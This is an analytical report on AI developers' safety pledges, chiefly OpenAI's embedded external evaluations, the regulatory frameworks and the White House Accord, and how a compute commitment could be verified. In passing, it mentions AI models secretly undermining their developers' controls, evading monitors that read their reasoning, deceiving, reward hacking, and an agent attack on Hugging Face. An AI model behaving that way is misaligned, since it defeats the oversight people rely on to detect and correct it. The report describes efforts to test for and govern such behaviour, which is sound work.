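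A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security and score zero because it published nothing about it. It may have good reason not to publish, since a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. Some of the scoring is also generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a company had changed anything because of its commitments or was already doing what it had promised.

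None of the 30 questions is about an amount of money, staff or computing power. The closest is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who usually deal with misuse of its products. To earn the point, a company had to identify the team and publish evidence that it gave the team adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection did, although OpenAI scored highest overall. Leike's complaint about computing power and Fortune's report on refused requests both appeared in 2024, within the study's period, but neither counted because OpenAI hadn't published them. The rule is the same for every company, but it lets each one influence its score by choosing what to disclose.

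Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommended that commitments fit each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights, and that the public be able to verify them, for example through a report six months after signing. By these standards, OpenAI's superalignment pledge was well targeted. It was partly precise, because it gave a share of compute and a baseline but no schedule. The public could not verify it, because OpenAI never published how much compute it had used.

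Asking companies directly can fill some of the gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers in its AI Safety Index, published companies' answers to a survey. One question was whether outsiders had tested a particular model before its release. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company said it had involved other organisations in evaluation but preferred not to name them. A grader can't check that answer without knowing which organisations to ask.

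### Why evaluators want to work inside

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and called it "employee-like access".

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, set out the reasons for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders had usually tested the finished model shortly before its public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator can't examine these procedures just by sending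 questions to a model.

OpenAI had already tried outside review on a small scale. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and the laptops stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

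Outside investigators that summer were limited by time and staff as well as access. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack on site for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time and more people would help with that as much as wider access would.

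### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, testing whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
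| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents, researchers | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
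| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo has published the most detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it divides its task into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions match claims a developer would make in a safety case. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

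OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its reports, though again not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". This improves on the summer arrangement with METR and Redwood, who could not disclose redactions at all.

A separate rule covers what employees tell the assessors. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the monitoring records or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines and the records are outside Apollo's agreed access, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having mistaken claims published, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

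METR chooses its own priorities within the training run it is examining, which is valuable because a company may not know where its own tests are weak. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a broader check of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. In October METR had proposed a wide survey of misalignment across a developer's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive".

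In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking among the behaviours that OpenAI's tests should catch. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an inspector, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may still make models safer, but the public should expect less from it as an outside check.

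### Is this the access Altman promised?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new AI safety program falls far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

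OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms support him on access, though he is not neutral, as a former employee in a dispute with the company. The dismissals may make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors, whatever the reason for them.

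OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. The restrictions also address a real commercial concern, since evaluators who work at several companies could carry secrets between them. That could justify keeping an assessor away from unreleased product plans, but it is a weaker reason to vet conversations about safety.

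The pledge counts as partly kept so far. Outside researchers are going into OpenAI with access to unreleased models and training records that few outsiders had before, but they have far less access than employees do. OpenAI set no date, so it could still deliver the rest. If it treats the November terms as full delivery, the verdict would change to "redefined". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the assessments to a White House agreement, and thezvi noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge.

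None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and keeps its commitments, though thezvi considers this an evaluator's main job. An assessor could read every record from the largest training run without learning what share of the company's computing power went to alignment research.

METR's autumn report on Anthropic drew on internal data, but that doesn't show whether METR's staff had the same access as employees. Publishing the policy proposal on embedded evaluators due in December would meet Anthropic's roadmap goal, but would not by itself keep Amodei's pledge, which is about access.

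### What the law reaches

California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this requirement, and the document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These include loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk. A model in the second tier can reliably escape detection, even by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for the parts on AI improving itself.

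When OpenAI published the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework still contains the company's practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). So OpenAI has one document written to satisfy regulators and another with its wider promises, and it can choose which promises to put in the regulatory one.

The legal duties mainly concern how a company assesses and limits the risks of its models. OpenAI could follow the risk-assessment procedures in its framework whether it used 1% or 20% of its computing power for alignment research. California requires companies to comply with their frameworks, so a pledge in a separate announcement, like the one of July 2023, isn't covered unless the company adds it to its framework. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Auditors and regulators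 may therefore see figures that the public doesn't, but their job is to check compliance with the law. Even a rule that risk managers must have adequate resources would not require a company to use a particular share of its computing power for alignment research.

State officials also have power over OpenAI. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Cutting an alignment team's computing power is arguably such a decision, but the concession doesn't specify how much the team must get. California also sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of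 control". Unlike voluntary commitments, lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal records.

#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Each company agreed that it should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. President Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". The signatories included Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had opposed an earlier plan for industry standards. thezvi expects the companies to follow provisions this basic.

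The Accord repeats most of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. It doesn't define "robust" controls, set a deadline, require companies to publish their auditors' findings, or include any promise about research or computing power. Its board committee is sensible, but thezvi points out that OpenAI already had one before the Hugging Face attack, and that it was either not informed or failed to act. The signatories did accept outside auditing, and they wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

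### What would make a compute promise checkable?

A company could make a pledge like OpenAI's checkable by publishing a page of figures. It would need to specify what it is measuring, because "a fifth" could refer to the number of chips or to their computing power. Suppose it owns 80,000 old chips and 20,000 new ones that are each four times as fast, which together equal 160,000 old chips. If the alignment team gets 20,000 old chips, it has a fifth of the chips but only an eighth of the computing power.

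| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | All chips owned or rented on 1 July, plus firm orders, measured as computing work per year and set to 100 |
| Purpose | Research on aligning systems that people can't supervise; excludes monitoring of products and ordinary safety training |
| Schedule | 5 units in each of four years |
| Use | 4 units in the first year, with 1 carried into the second |
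| Confirmation | An outside assessor checked the baseline and a random sample of computing jobs |

Anyone could see from these entries that the company had missed its first-year target by a fifth and owed 6 units in the second year. They could also object if the company later counted product monitoring toward its target. Because the baseline is an index, competitors would not learn how many chips the company owns. Only the assessor would need to see the real total and the records of who ran which jobs.

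An assessor's confirmation matters most where a project's purpose is hard to define. A team might label a training run "alignment" because it produced a more obedient model, although its main purpose was a better product. An assessor could read the project's description and question the researchers, which is one more reason to give assessors access to staff. A yearly total of computing power is also better than a figure for one week, since a company could favour alignment in the week it measures. Anthropic's figures on how it divided its computing power covered one week of July 2026, but they show that a leading developer can publish such a breakdown.

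OpenAI could still let outsiders check its 2023 pledge, which entered its fourth year in July 2026. It would have to disclose how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, which work it has counted toward the pledge since then, and how much computing power that work used each year.
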